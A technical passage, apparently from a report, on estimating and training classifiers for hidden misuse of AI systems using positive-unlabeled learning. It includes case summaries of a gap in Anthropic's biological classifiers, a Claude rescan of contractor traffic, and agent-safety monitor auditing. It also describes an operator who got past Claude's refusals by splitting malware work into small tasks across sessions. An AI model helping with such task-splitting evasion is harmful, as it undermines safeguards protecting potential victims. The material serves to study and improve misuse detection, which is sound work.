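Within each kind, the detectors work independently, so the formula gives the right total. A developer who can sort the detected cases into crude and careful can therefore estimate each kind separately and add the results. Pooling the cases gives an estimate of 8,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7,550 to 8,450. The true figure of 10,000 falls outside this interval because the interval accounts only for chance variation, not for the bias from pooling.

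The estimate can also be too high. If A's finds lead to immediate bans, B has no later activity from those accounts to check, and the overlap shrinks. With 300 finds in common instead of 600, the formula gives 16,000. False positives that appear on only one list also raise the estimate, so reviewers should confirm the finds before calculating it.

Misuse that neither detector can recognize doesn't affect any of the three counts. Using a random audit as the second detector can avoid this problem, because the audit's chance of selecting a conversation doesn't depend on how easy the misuse is to detect. But this again requires tens of thousands of reviews.

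### Anthropic's rescan of contractor traffic

An AI reviewer can read far more traffic than people can, which removes sampling error but not reviewer error. Anthropic used one to search almost a year of traffic that its biological classifiers had missed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), based on the company's August risk report, describes how the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and alert logging.

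Anthropic then instructed its Claude Sonnet 5 model to flag harmful biological content in every human turn from the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Many came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous answers.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

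Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same breakdown. Staff read all 62 transcripts in the third row, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

The staff's reading answers the question for the 62 exchanges, to the extent that their judgment was sound. For the unflagged exchanges, the answer depends on how much misuse Sonnet 5 misses, and The Next Web reports neither a figure for this nor a review of those exchanges. The table assumes that the scan has the same chance of flagging each misuse conversation, independently of the others. It shows how many misuse conversations could be present with at least a 5% chance that the scan flags none of them.

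| Chance of flagging each misuse conversation | Most that could plausibly go unflagged |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

If Sonnet 5 is good at this task, scanning everything gives much stronger evidence than a random sample. If staff had instead read 5,000 random exchanges and found no misuse, up to about 80,000 of the 133 million could still have been misuse. But the table assumes independence, and one person who had learned to phrase requests as routine laboratory questions might get every conversation past the scan.

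Anthropic could test the scan on its red-teaming traffic. If its records show how many of those conversations sought dangerous biological help, the share of these that Sonnet 5 flagged estimates the scan's true positive rate. A contractor hiding a real plan might write less openly than a tester, so the estimate would probably be too high for real misuse.

The excluded transcripts may also include misuse. The Next Web cites a footnote in which Anthropic says a malicious actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. The article adds that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff read only 30 red-teaming transcripts. If they drew those from the 378 flagged ones and none was misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be misuse at 95% confidence. The article doesn't mention anyone reading the 757 from Anthropic's own teams.

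The counts also don't give a misuse rate or even a flag rate, because the 133 million are exchanges and the 1,197 are transcripts, each of which may contain many exchanges.

An audit drawn from the classifiers' logs could not have found this gap, however large the sample, because the affected traffic never entered those logs. Before sampling, the developer has to check that the list it samples from is complete, for example by comparing its length with the number of requests its servers handled. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

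### Choosing the next conversation to review

The audits above fix their sampling plan in advance. In active learning, an algorithm instead chooses each example for review based on earlier answers, usually to train a classifier with fewer labels. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) gives the first theoretical analysis of how many reviews active learning needs when the answers can only be positive.

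In their model, a reviewer who receives a misuse conversation confirms it with probability ω. If the conversation is benign or the reviewer fails to recognize the misuse, the algorithm receives no label, not even a benign one. Every misuse conversation has the same chance ω of confirmation, so this is SCAR applied to reviewers instead of detectors.

The algorithm starts with a family of possible classifiers, one of which must be perfect. When the developer knows the overall misuse rate π, the algorithm works as follows:

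1. It discards every classifier that flags noticeably more than a share π of traffic.
2. It draws conversations at random but sends one for review only if the remaining classifiers disagree about it.
3. When the reviewer confirms misuse, it discards every classifier that didn't flag that conversation. Otherwise it discards none.
4. It stops when the remaining classifiers disagree about no more than a chosen share ε of traffic, and returns any of them.

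The first step, which limits a classifier to flagging at most a share π of traffic, makes up for the missing benign labels. Without this limit, a classifier that flagged everything would pass every review. Under the limit, a classifier misses at least one misuse conversation for each benign conversation it flags. Using confirmed misuse to reduce the misses therefore also limits the false alarms.

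The number of reviews grows roughly in proportion to

θ² · ln(1/ε) · (d · ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ω

where d is the family's VC dimension and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% only about doubles this number, whereas the sample needed without active choice grows about a hundredfold or more. Halving ω, the reviewer's chance of recognizing misuse, doubles it.

The term θ, called the disagreement coefficient, can cancel this advantage when misuse is rare. It is based on the classifiers that differ from a given one on at most a share r of traffic. The share of traffic on which any of them disagree is divided by r, and θ is the largest such ratio across values of r. If classifiers that each differ on 0.1% of traffic together disagree about only 1% of it, the ratio is 10. If the family includes a classifier for every subset of that size where misuse might be,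 together they disagree about all traffic and the ratio is 1,000.

Mansouri and colleagues prove that, until the algorithm reaches its target, at least 1/(4θ) of the conversations sent for review are misuse. For θ = 10, that is 2.5%, or 25 times the log's overall misuse rate of 0.1%. For θ = 1,000, the guarantee is only 0.025%, which is lower than the rate expected from drawing conversations at random.

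The developer doesn't need to know π in advance. A second version of the algorithm starts by allowing classifiers to flag up to 100% of traffic. When reviewers confirm too few of the disputed conversations, the algorithm treats the misuse rate as no more than half the cap and halves the cap. About ten halvings would bring it down to the log's 0.1%.

The algorithm deliberately sends disputed conversations for review, so the confirmed share is not an estimate of the hidden rate. Mansouri and colleagues cite 2020 work by Perini and colleagues that uses active reviews to estimate the rate, though without a guarantee on how many reviews it needs.

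The analysis also assumes that reviewers never mark benign use as misuse. One such mistake could make the algorithm discard the perfect classifier, which wouldn't flag that conversation. The reviewer in the earlier example makes five such mistakes in 5,000 random reviews, so a developer would need to double-check each misuse label before passing it to the algorithm.

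## Training a classifier that allows for hidden misuse

Once a developer has an estimate of the detection rate c or the hidden rate ρ, it can train a classifier that accounts for hidden misuse. The main methods differ in how they treat unlabeled conversations. Two-step methods pick out the ones that are almost certainly benign and use those as the benign training examples. Elkan and Noto's weighting counts each unlabeled conversation as partly misuse and partly benign. Unbiased risk estimation treats all of them as benign and then subtracts the resulting error. Its non-negative form prevents this subtraction from pushing the estimated error on benign conversations below zero.

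### Picking out reliable negatives

According to Bekker and Davis, two-step methods assume that the classes don't overlap and that similar examples usually belong to the same class. If both assumptions hold, an unlabeled conversation that looks nothing like any labeled misuse is probably benign. The developer collects such conversations as "reliable negatives" and then trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the labeled misuse.

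The spy technique is one way to find reliable negatives. The developer hides some labeled conversations, the spies, among the unlabeled ones and trains a naive classifier on the result. The developer then treats any unlabeled conversation that scores below every spy as a reliable negative. Under SCAR, spies and hidden misuse should get similar scores, so with 400 spies, about one hidden misuse conversation in 401 should score below them all, or about 15 of the 6,000 in the log. With 10 spies, it would be about 545.

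Adding more spies makes the negatives purer but can shrink the training data, because the lowest-scoring spy sets the cutoff below which conversations count as negatives. If one spy comes from the dating-app scam and reads like ordinary roleplay, most benign traffic may score above it and drop out of the training data. Other techniques work without spies. They measure how far each conversation is from the nearest labeled ones, or group similar conversations and keep the groups that contain no labeled ones.

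Training can also use some of the leftover conversations. In one version, the developer trains a support vector machine, adds the leftover conversations that it classifies as benign to the negatives, and repeats. One rule is to stop when the classifier misses more than 5% of the labeled positives.

*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) points out that two-step methods are hard to use when positives are rare, because they need enough labeled positives to choose good spies or form clear groups. The log avoids that problem with 4,000 labels, but its unlabeled traffic is already 99.94% benign, and making it purer removes the benign conversations that look most like misuse.

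Suppose the lowest-scoring spy scores higher than 95% of unlabeled traffic. The developer then leaves the other 499,800 conversations out of training. About 494,000 of them are benign, including many of the security questions and fraud-prevention chats that would be most useful as harmless training examples. If the final classifier flags only 2% of these benign conversations, it raises about 9,900 false alarms, nearly twice as many as the example classifier.

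### Counting a conversation as partly misuse

Elkan and Noto's weighting keeps all the unlabeled traffic. The developer first trains a naive classifier, whose score g estimates the chance of a label. The earlier formula for unlabeled traffic then gives the chance that an unlabeled conversation is misuse:

w = (1 − c)/c · g/(1 − g)

With c = 0.4 and g = 0.2, this is 1.5 × 0.25, or 0.375. The developer puts two copies of the conversation into a new training set, one marked as misuse with a weight of 0.375 and one marked as benign with a weight of 0.625. Each labeled conversation goes in once, as misuse, with a weight of 1. The developer then trains a second classifier on the weighted data.

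Suppose 1,000 conversations have a score of 0.2. About 200 of them have labels, and the other 800 count as 800 × 0.375 = 300 misuse conversations. That makes 500 in all, so the second classifier learns that half of such conversations are misuse. The result depends heavily on c:

| Assumed c | Weight as misuse | Hidden misuse among the 800 | Misuse among all 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.0625 | 50 | 25% |
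| 0.40 | 0.375 | 300 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 600 | 80% |

The last column is g/c, which the developer could have calculated without training a second classifier. But the second classifier learns the chance of misuse itself, which models such as logistic regression may fit better than the chance of a label.

Errors in the first classifier carry over to the second, so each conversation's score should again come from a model that didn't train on it. A score above c gives a weight above 1, which can't be a probability, so the developer has to cap the weight at 1.

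Adding up the weights is a quick way to check the scores. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the weights over the log's unlabeled traffic should total about 1.5 × 4,000 = 6,000. A total of 60,000 would mean that the scores need recalibrating. But the check can't reveal a wrong c, because changing c changes the actual and expected totals by the same factor. With an assumed c of 0.25, both would be about 12,000.

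### Subtracting hidden misuse from the loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, which measures how wrong its scores are. With the common log loss, a misuse score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the correct label is "misuse" and 2.3 if it is "benign". Researchers call the average loss over a set of traffic the risk, and it is easy to calculate when every conversation has a correct label. Du Plessis and colleagues developed unbiased risk estimation, which estimates the risk without any confirmed benign examples.

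The derivation uses four averages, where m is the share of misuse in the unlabeled set:

- M₊ is the average loss on misuse when the target answer is "misuse".
- M₋ is the average loss on misuse when the target answer is "benign".
- B₋ is the average loss on benign use when the target answer is "benign".
- U₋ is the average loss on the unlabeled set when the target answer is "benign".

The risk that the developer wants to reduce is

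risk = m · M₊ + (1 − m) · B₋

The developer can't measure B₋ directly. But the unlabeled set is a mixture of misuse and benign use, so

U₋ = m · M₋ + (1 − m) · B₋

Moving the misuse part to the other side gives (1 − m) · B₋ = U₋ − m · M₋, and therefore

risk = m · M₊ + U₋ − m · M₋

Under SCAR, the developer can estimate M₊ and M₋ from labeled misuse and U₋ from the unlabeled set. The only other number the developer needs is m, which is π in the two-sample design and ρ in the one-sample design. When m is ρ, the formula gives the risk on the unlabeled traffic alone.

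For a single log, Bekker and Davis give weights that recover the risk over all traffic. Each unlabeled conversation counts as benign with weight 1. Each labeled conversation counts both as misuse, with weight 1/c, and as benign, with the negative weight 1 − 1/c.

| | Weight each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4,000 labeled conversations, as misuse | 2.5 | 10,000 |
| 4,000 labeled conversations, as benign | −1.5 | −6,000 |
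| 9,996,000 unlabeled conversations, as benign | 1 | 9,996,000 |

The benign weights total 9,990,000 and the misuse weights total 10,000, exactly matching the true counts. The labeled conversations stand in for the 6,000 hidden ones and cancel their contribution to the benign total. With an assumed c of 0.8, they would cancel the contribution of only 1,000.

Many training programs don't accept negative weights. A loss function avoids them if its losses for the two answers always add up to 1. M₋ is then 1 − M₊, and the risk becomes 2m · M₊ + U₋ − m. An ordinary program can minimize this by treating the task as labeled against unlabeled data, with different weights. But such losses are never convex, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best, even for a simple model.

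Doing without confirmed benign examples costs little when misuse is this rare. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, restate a result that compares error guarantees for PU learning and ordinary supervised learning. PU learning has the tighter guarantee when

π/√(labeled positives) + 1/√(unlabeled) < (1 − π)/√(confirmed negatives)

With 4,000 labels and 10,000,000 randomly drawn unlabeled conversations, ordinary learning would need about nine million confirmed benign conversations to match PU learning, because unlabeled traffic is already almost entirely benign. This result requires SCAR, the correct π and a model that isn't too flexible.

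### When the estimate goes below zero

Suppose a fifth of an unlabeled set is misuse, so that m = ρ = 0.2. The average loss for the answer "benign" is 2.0 on labeled misuse and 0.3 on the unlabeled set. The estimated benign part of the risk is then

0.3 − 0.2 × 2.0 = −0.1

A true average loss can't be negative. If hidden misuse had the same loss as labeled misuse, it alone would contribute 0.4 to the unlabeled average, so an average of 0.3 would be impossible. The model must be scoring the two differently.

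Memorization is usually the cause. It pushes labeled scores up, which raises M₋, and unlabeled scores down, which lowers U₋. The estimated risk therefore keeps falling even as the model gets worse at recognizing hidden misuse. Log loss puts no upper limit on M₋, so the estimate can fall indefinitely.

Kiryo and colleagues replace a negative benign part with zero:

risk = m · M₊ + max(0, U₋ − m · M₋)

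In the example, the −0.1 becomes 0, and pushing it lower no longer reduces the loss. Their algorithm trains the network on small batches of data, and when the benign part for a batch drops below a chosen tolerance, the algorithm takes a step that raises it.

They illustrated the effect using handwritten digits, with even digits as positives, 100 labeled examples and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The unbiased version's risk on the training data fell below zero. Its test risk started lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives, but ended higher. The non-negative version finished with the lowest test risk of the three. About half of the digits were positive, so the subtraction was large.

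A negative estimate can also mean that the assumed rate is too high. Suppose misuse makes up 10% of the unlabeled set and has a loss of 2.0, while benign use has a loss of 0.1. The unlabeled average is 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29. A developer who assumes 20% subtracts 0.4 and gets −0.11, even if the model hasn't memorized anything. The non-negative form would then hold back a model that was learning correctly. The same thing happens if hidden misuse resembles benign use more closely than labeled misuse does, because the hidden misuse has a lower loss than the developer subtracts.

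### All traffic and a review queue

At the log's hidden rate of 0.06%, the same losses give

0.3 − 0.0006 × 2.0 = 0.2988

The correction is 0.0012, or 0.4% of the unlabeled loss. The non-negative form has no effect here because the estimate becomes negative only if the unlabeled loss falls below 0.0012.

That can happen late in training, when the model scores nearly all benign traffic correctly. Small batches make it more likely. A random batch of 1,000 unlabeled conversations from the log has a 55% chance of containing no hidden misuse, but the method still subtracts 0.0012. If the average benign loss in the batch is 0.0005, the estimate is negative by chance. This noise is one reason for the tolerance in Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm.

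The correction barely changes the average loss, but it can still matter for the few conversations that resemble misuse. In the earlier group of 1,000 similar conversations, naive training counts 360 as misuse and 640 as benign. The unbiased weights change these to the true counts, 900 and 100. The correction therefore affects the predicted probabilities and which conversations exceed a fixed threshold, though under SCAR it shouldn't change the ranking.

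The correction is much larger in a queue that an earlier classifier has filtered. Among the unlabeled conversations that the log's classifier flags, the hidden rate is 48%. If the developer trains another classifier to sort this queue, a loss of 2.0 on misuse gives a correction of 0.96. A large network can also memorize a queue this small, so the non-negative form is more useful there than on the full log.

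The labeled examples for such a classifier must also be ones that the first classifier flags. It flags 3,200 of the 4,000 labeled conversations, and under SCAR these resemble the misuse in the queue. The other 800 are left out because they resemble misuse that never reaches the queue.

### Giving misuse more weight

Missed misuse adds very little to the average loss over all traffic. A model that labels everything benign misclassifies only 0.1% of the log, so training can converge to this solution. Zavitsanos and Paliouras note that the positive part of the non-negative risk is close to zero when positives are rare, and that unlabeled data dominate the rest of the risk.

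The simplest response is to give labeled conversations more weight. In naive training, this is equivalent to lowering the threshold. If c = 0.4 and each unlabeled conversation has a weight of 1, an ideal model with its threshold at 0.5 behaves as follows:

| Weight on each labeled conversation | Chance of misuse needed for a flag |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | impossible to reach |
| 4 | 50% |
| 24 | 10% |
| 2,499 | 0.1% |

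The weight of 4 comes from a rule in Bekker and Davis that weights labeled examples by 1 − c/2 and unlabeled ones by c/2, which are 0.8 and 0.2 here. Unbiased risk estimation with losses that add up to 1 gives the same ratio. If the developer believed c was 0.8, the rule would give a ratio of 1.5, and the model would flag only conversations that were certain to be misuse. The last row is the balanced training described earlier.

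Giving misuse extra weight in training shifts the classifier's decision threshold but doesn't produce accurate probabilities. A developer who expects to adjust the threshold after training can leave out the extra weight, as long as the model learns the probabilities well enough. The weight is more useful when the model would otherwise ignore misuse during training.

In unbiased risk estimation, the extra weight should apply only to the first term, m · M₊. Multiplying that term by 9 makes an ideal model flag anything with more than a 10% chance of misuse. Setting m to 0.5 throughout, as if the classes were balanced, would subtract 1.0 from 0.3 with the losses above, removing misuse that was never in the unlabeled set.

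In a method for several classes of positives, Zhang and colleagues likewise put more weight on the penalty for classifying a known positive as negative. One reason they give is that the subtraction is unstable.

Zavitsanos and Paliouras weight examples by difficulty instead. They combine the non-negative risk with focal loss, which multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class and γ is a setting. Suppose a model gives every benign conversation a 1% chance of misuse and every misuse conversation a 10% chance. If the true classes were known, the log's benign conversations would contribute about 100,000 to the total log loss, and its misuse conversations about 23,000. With γ = 2, the benign total falls to about 10 and the misuse total to about 18,700.

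This helps the model focus on misuse that is hard to tell from benign use. Zavitsanos and Paliouras consider such overlap between classes the main reason rare positives are difficult to classify. They report state-of-the-art results on imbalanced data, both on 14 public data sets and in detecting misstatements in company accounts. But training also treats a high-scoring unlabeled conversation as a difficult benign example, even if it is hidden misuse. The subtraction cancels this error on average only if the assumed rate is right and labeled misuse resembles hidden misuse.

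### Training for a low false positive rate

A misuse classifier has to work at a very low false positive rate, so its performance at higher rates hardly matters. Kumagai and colleagues train a classifier to directly maximize the partial AUC, which is the average true positive rate over a chosen range of false positive rates, such as 0 to 10%.

To calculate it, the method needs the score at which the false positive rate reaches the end of the range. It finds this score with the earlier subtraction formula for the share of benign use flagged. It then compares each labeled positive with the unlabeled examples in that range and adjusts the model so the labeled positives score higher. Some of those unlabeled examples are also positives, so the method compares labeled positives with one another to estimate the effect of these hidden positives, then subtracts it.

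The main tests used the same eight data sets as the earlier comparison of estimated and true rates. Each classifier trained on 30, 50 or 100 labeled positives and 5,000 unlabeled examples. One comparison method also trained for partial AUC but treated all unlabeled examples as negative. Another, a two-step method, ranked the unlabeled examples, marked the top share π as positive and the rest as negative, and trained again.

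The table averages the published results over the eight data sets, for false positive rates up to 20%. A random ranking would score 0.10.

| Positives in the unlabeled data | Unlabeled treated as negative | Non-negative risk | Two-step | New method |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

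Allowing for hidden positives made a large difference at 30% but almost none at 1%, where the naive version did as well as the new method. The 1% tests had 50 hidden positives and between 30 and 100 labeled ones, or 0.5 to 1.7 hidden positives per label, a range that includes the log's ratio of 1.5. If detection is close to SCAR, these results suggest that a developer who only needs a ranking may gain little from the correction.

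The non-negative risk did badly when positives were rare. On a mammography dataset with 2.3% positives, its partial AUC for false positive rates up to 10% was 0.001, meaning that its highest-scoring examples were almost all negative. A random ranking would score 0.05, while the naive version scored 0.780 and the new method 0.784. Kumagai and colleagues attribute the poor result to the method not being designed for imbalanced classes or partial AUC. They didn't test it with extra weight on the positives, so the comparison doesn't show how well a developer could make it work.

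The non-negative risk was also sensitive to the assumed rate. On the CIFAR10 photographs, its score rose from 0.116 with the true rate of 20% to 0.494 with an estimate of 38%. On IJCNN, a set of numerical records, its score fell from 0.543 with the true rate to 0.198 with an estimate of 11%. A higher assumed rate gives positives more weight, which may explain why the wrong rate helped on CIFAR10 but hurt on IJCNN.

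The false positive rates in these tests are far too high for misuse detection. At a rate of 10%, a classifier would flag 999,000 of the log's benign conversations, compared with 5,196 at the example threshold. Training for rates below 0.05% would also require much larger batches than the 1,000 unlabeled examples used in the experiments, because on average only half an example per batch would fall in that range.

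A wrong π also does more harm there. At the log's usual threshold, the classifier flags about 0.132% of all traffic and 80% of misuse. With the true π of 0.1%, the subtraction gives a false positive rate of 0.052%. With an assumed π of 0.2%, it gives −0.028%. The method would treat this as zero and then train on the wrong part of the ranking.

### Choosing a method

Bekker and Davis base the choice of method on which assumptions are likely to hold. They prefer two-step methods when the classes are clearly separate, because these tolerate departures from SCAR better. When the classes lie close together and SCAR holds, they recommend methods that use the rate of positives. To get accurate probabilities, they suggest unbiased risk estimation rather than weighting the two classes.

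Two-step methods are less suitable for ordinary AI traffic because misuse there often overlaps with benign use. If the developer needs a ranking, a naive classifier is still the obvious starting point. If the developer needs a probability, Elkan and Noto's weighting is easier to add to existing software than unbiased risk estimation because all its weights are positive. However, it depends on a well-calibrated first classifier. The non-negative form of unbiased risk estimation suits a large network and a filtered queue in which misuse is common.

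### Tests on prompts and agent logs

None of the tests above used AI traffic. The lowest rate in Kumagai and colleagues' experiments was 1%, which is ten times the log's overall misuse rate.

*VLMGuard* (2024) detects malicious prompts to models that accept both images and text. Like PU learning, it treats user prompts as a mixture of mostly benign prompts and a few malicious ones. But it trains its detector without any labeled misuse, so it doesn't use the information a developer has from past investigations.

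A closer case is *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which studies monitors that raise an alarm when an AI agent's actions look unsafe. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The study covers 510 alarms from four combinations of data set and monitor, and the share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the combinations. The aim is to put the likely false alarms at the top of a reviewer's list.

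In this work the positive class is safe behavior, whereas in misuse detection it is misuse. The labeled positives are records that people have verified as safe and that raised no alarm. The unlabeled set consists of the alarms, so it is much more like a filtered review queue than like all traffic.

The method first learns what distinguishes the verified safe records from alarms as a whole. It then shifts the safe records towards the boundary between the two, so that they look more like the false alarms it has to find. It also reduces the penalty for giving a high safety score to an alarm that is plausibly false. Several models trained this way each rank the alarms, and a final model learns from their median ranking. The method then adjusts the final model's ranking by comparing related alarms with one another and with safe records from similar tasks.

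The area under the precision–recall curve averaged 0.644 over the four combinations. This is roughly the average precision as a reviewer works down the list. A random order would score about the same as the share of false alarms, which was somewhere between 0.39 and 0.58 here. Eight existing PU methods scored between about 0.47 and 0.59, so the weakest may have done no better than chance.

When reviewers could check 5% of the alarms, the new method found a third more false alarms than the best existing one. If the test used the same 510 alarms, reviewers checked only about 26, so the gain could be a few alarms.

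Yan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how the records are labeled. The monitor accepted the verified safe records but rejected the safe records they want to find, so a PU classifier trained on these labels without adjustment may reproduce the monitor's mistakes. Misuse detection has the same problem in reverse, because existing detectors caught the labeled misuse but missed the hidden misuse.

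## When detection finds some kinds of misuse more often than others

Most of the methods described so far assume SCAR, so a single detection rate c applies to every kind of misuse. But real detectors respond to some features more than others. For example, Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to develop malware aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the company's safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A detector that reads one conversation at a time would have similar trouble with work divided this way, although a refusal isn't a label.

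Suppose the log's 10,000 misuse conversations are of two types. Type A is open misuse, such as a direct request for a password-stealing program. Type B is misuse that an operator has split into small, ordinary-looking tasks.

| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Labeled | 3,750 | 250 | 4,000 |
| Hidden | 1,250 | 4,750 | 6,000 |
| Chance of detection | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

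The totals are the same as before, but the labeled cases are no longer representative of the misuse that detection missed. Type A makes up 94% of labeled misuse, while type B makes up 79% of hidden misuse.

### Replacing c with a detection propensity

Under SAR, the detection propensity e(x) replaces c. SAR assumes that two misuse conversations with the same recorded features have the same chance of detection. Here e(x) is 0.75 for type A and 0.05 for type B, and c is the average of e(x) over all misuse.

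The propensity can combine the chances of several steps. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both healthy and ill patients but store only positive results. The propensity is then the chance of a test times the chance that a positive result is recorded. Similarly, if a developer's reviewers see 10% of type B misuse and recognize half of what they see, the propensity for type B is 0.05.

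SAR can fail when detection depends on something the log doesn't record, such as a tip from another company, because two conversations with identical recorded features may then have different chances of detection. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that nobody can adjust for a feature they can't observe. The developer can reduce this problem by recording where each lead came from.

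### How the ranking can reverse

The chance of a label is e(x) · P(y = 1 | x), so when e(x) varies, the naive classifier's scores no longer shrink by the same factor everywhere. Suppose the misuse falls into four groups of 5,000 similar conversations, each of which also contains benign use:

| Group | Misuse | Labeled | Ideal naive score | Score divided by c | True chance of misuse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
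| Type A, mostly misuse | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 80% |
| Type A, mostly benign | 1,000 | 750 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 20% |
| Type B, mostly misuse | 4,000 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Type B, mostly benign | 1,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 20% |

A type B conversation with an 80% chance of misuse scores 0.04, while a type A conversation with a 20% chance scores 0.15. Dividing both scores by c doesn't change their order, and it gives the top group an impossible probability of 1.5. That result would be a useful warning if the developer knew c from an audit.

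The reversal matters even more when reviewers search unlabeled traffic, because the naive ranking would send them to the type A group first. That group is mostly benign, and detection has already found most of its misuse, so only 250 of its 4,250 unlabeled conversations (6%) are misuse. In the type B group, which is mostly misuse, 3,800 of the 4,800 unlabeled conversations (79%) are misuse.

Unequal detection doesn't always reverse the ranking. Bekker and Davis describe an assumption, called the probabilistic gap, under which conversations that are more likely to be misuse also have a higher detection propensity. Both factors then raise the score, so the order stays the same. The assumption may be realistic when detectors miss only borderline cases, but it fails here because type B misuse is hard to detect even in traffic where misuse is common.

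### How the hidden rate comes out too low

Suppose now that the features separate misuse from benign use completely, which is the most favorable case for the estimators described earlier. They look for the group with the smallest ratio of unlabeled traffic to its share of labeled misuse:

- Type A has 1,250 unlabeled conversations and 93.75% of the labels, which gives 1,250 / 0.9375 = 1,333.
- Type B has 4,750 unlabeled conversations and 6.25% of the labels, which gives 4,750 / 0.0625 = 76,000.

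The smaller figure becomes the estimate, so the developer believes that 1,333 misuse conversations are hidden when the actual number is 6,000. The corresponding detection rate is 0.75, the propensity of the type of misuse that detection finds best. Elkan and Noto's averaging does little better, giving a detection rate of about 0.71 and about 1,660 hidden conversations.

Benign conversations that resemble misuse shift the estimate in the opposite direction. In the four mixed groups above, the smallest ratio gives an estimate of 2,667 hidden conversations. With enough overlap, the two errors could cancel out, but the developer would have no way to tell whether they had.

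A statistical test of SCAR can miss the problem for the same reason. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* proposes a test that takes π as known, although users would normally have to estimate it. The test approximates the full set of misuse by adding the highest-scoring unlabeled conversations to the labeled ones until the total matches π. It then repeatedly assigns labels at random within that set and checks whether the real labels look unusual by comparison.

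With the true π and complete separation, the set contains 5,000 conversations of each type. Type B makes up half the set but only 6% of the labels, so the test should reject SCAR. With the biased estimate, the test adds only 1,333 unlabeled conversations to the set, about 1,250 of type A and 83 of type B. Type B then makes up 6% of both the set and the labels, so the test does not reject SCAR.

### Evidence that detected cases are a selected group

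Other fields have similar trouble with selective labels, which exist only for cases that someone decided to check. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects them to verification bias in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong because only some patients receive the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from lending, financial auditing and content moderation.

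Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose these from the accounts it banned in that period because it had enough detail about them to assess the attackers' techniques. An account therefore had to be both detected and well documented to enter the study.

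Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (moving from one computer to another inside a network). The shares among all attackers could be quite different from those among the chosen accounts. If accounts involved in lateral movement were twice as likely as others to leave enough detail to be chosen, they would have made up about 3.4% of banned accounts. If they were also a fifth as likely as others to be caught, they would have made up about 15% of all malicious cyber accounts.

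Changes in detection can also distort trends. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Anthropic considers this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but a change in which accounts it detected or documented could produce the same rise.

Anthropic's biological safety classifier has a gap that the company chose to leave. Besides the venom atlas described earlier, the classifier let through most of the work of a researcher who redesigned toxins by computer for a national research program. The researcher also told Claude to keep some descriptions vague in progress reports. Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed in both cases, because it focuses on novices and known weapons. By contrast, the classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for research to alter how the chikungunya virus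 spreads and evades immunity.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these researchers intended harm. But if a developer adopted a broader policy that counted all three projects as misuse, this classifier's labels would cover the virus work and almost none of the toxin work. Anthropic banned both toxin accounts under its regional policy instead.

### Weighting each label by its detection propensity

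If the developer knows e(x), it can correct for unequal detection. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, reason that each labeled example with propensity e represents an average of 1/e positives, itself and 1/e − 1 unlabeled ones. The developer can therefore train with the weights from unbiased risk estimation, replacing c with e(x).

| | Labeled | Weight using c | Implied misuse | Weight using e(x) | Implied misuse |
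|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Type A | 3,750 | 2.5 | 9,375 | 1.33 | 5,000 |
| Type B | 250 | 2.5 | 625 | 20 | 5,000 |

Both sets of weights imply 10,000 misuse conversations in total, but using c makes nearly all of them type A. Bekker and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the true loss on average when the propensities are correct.

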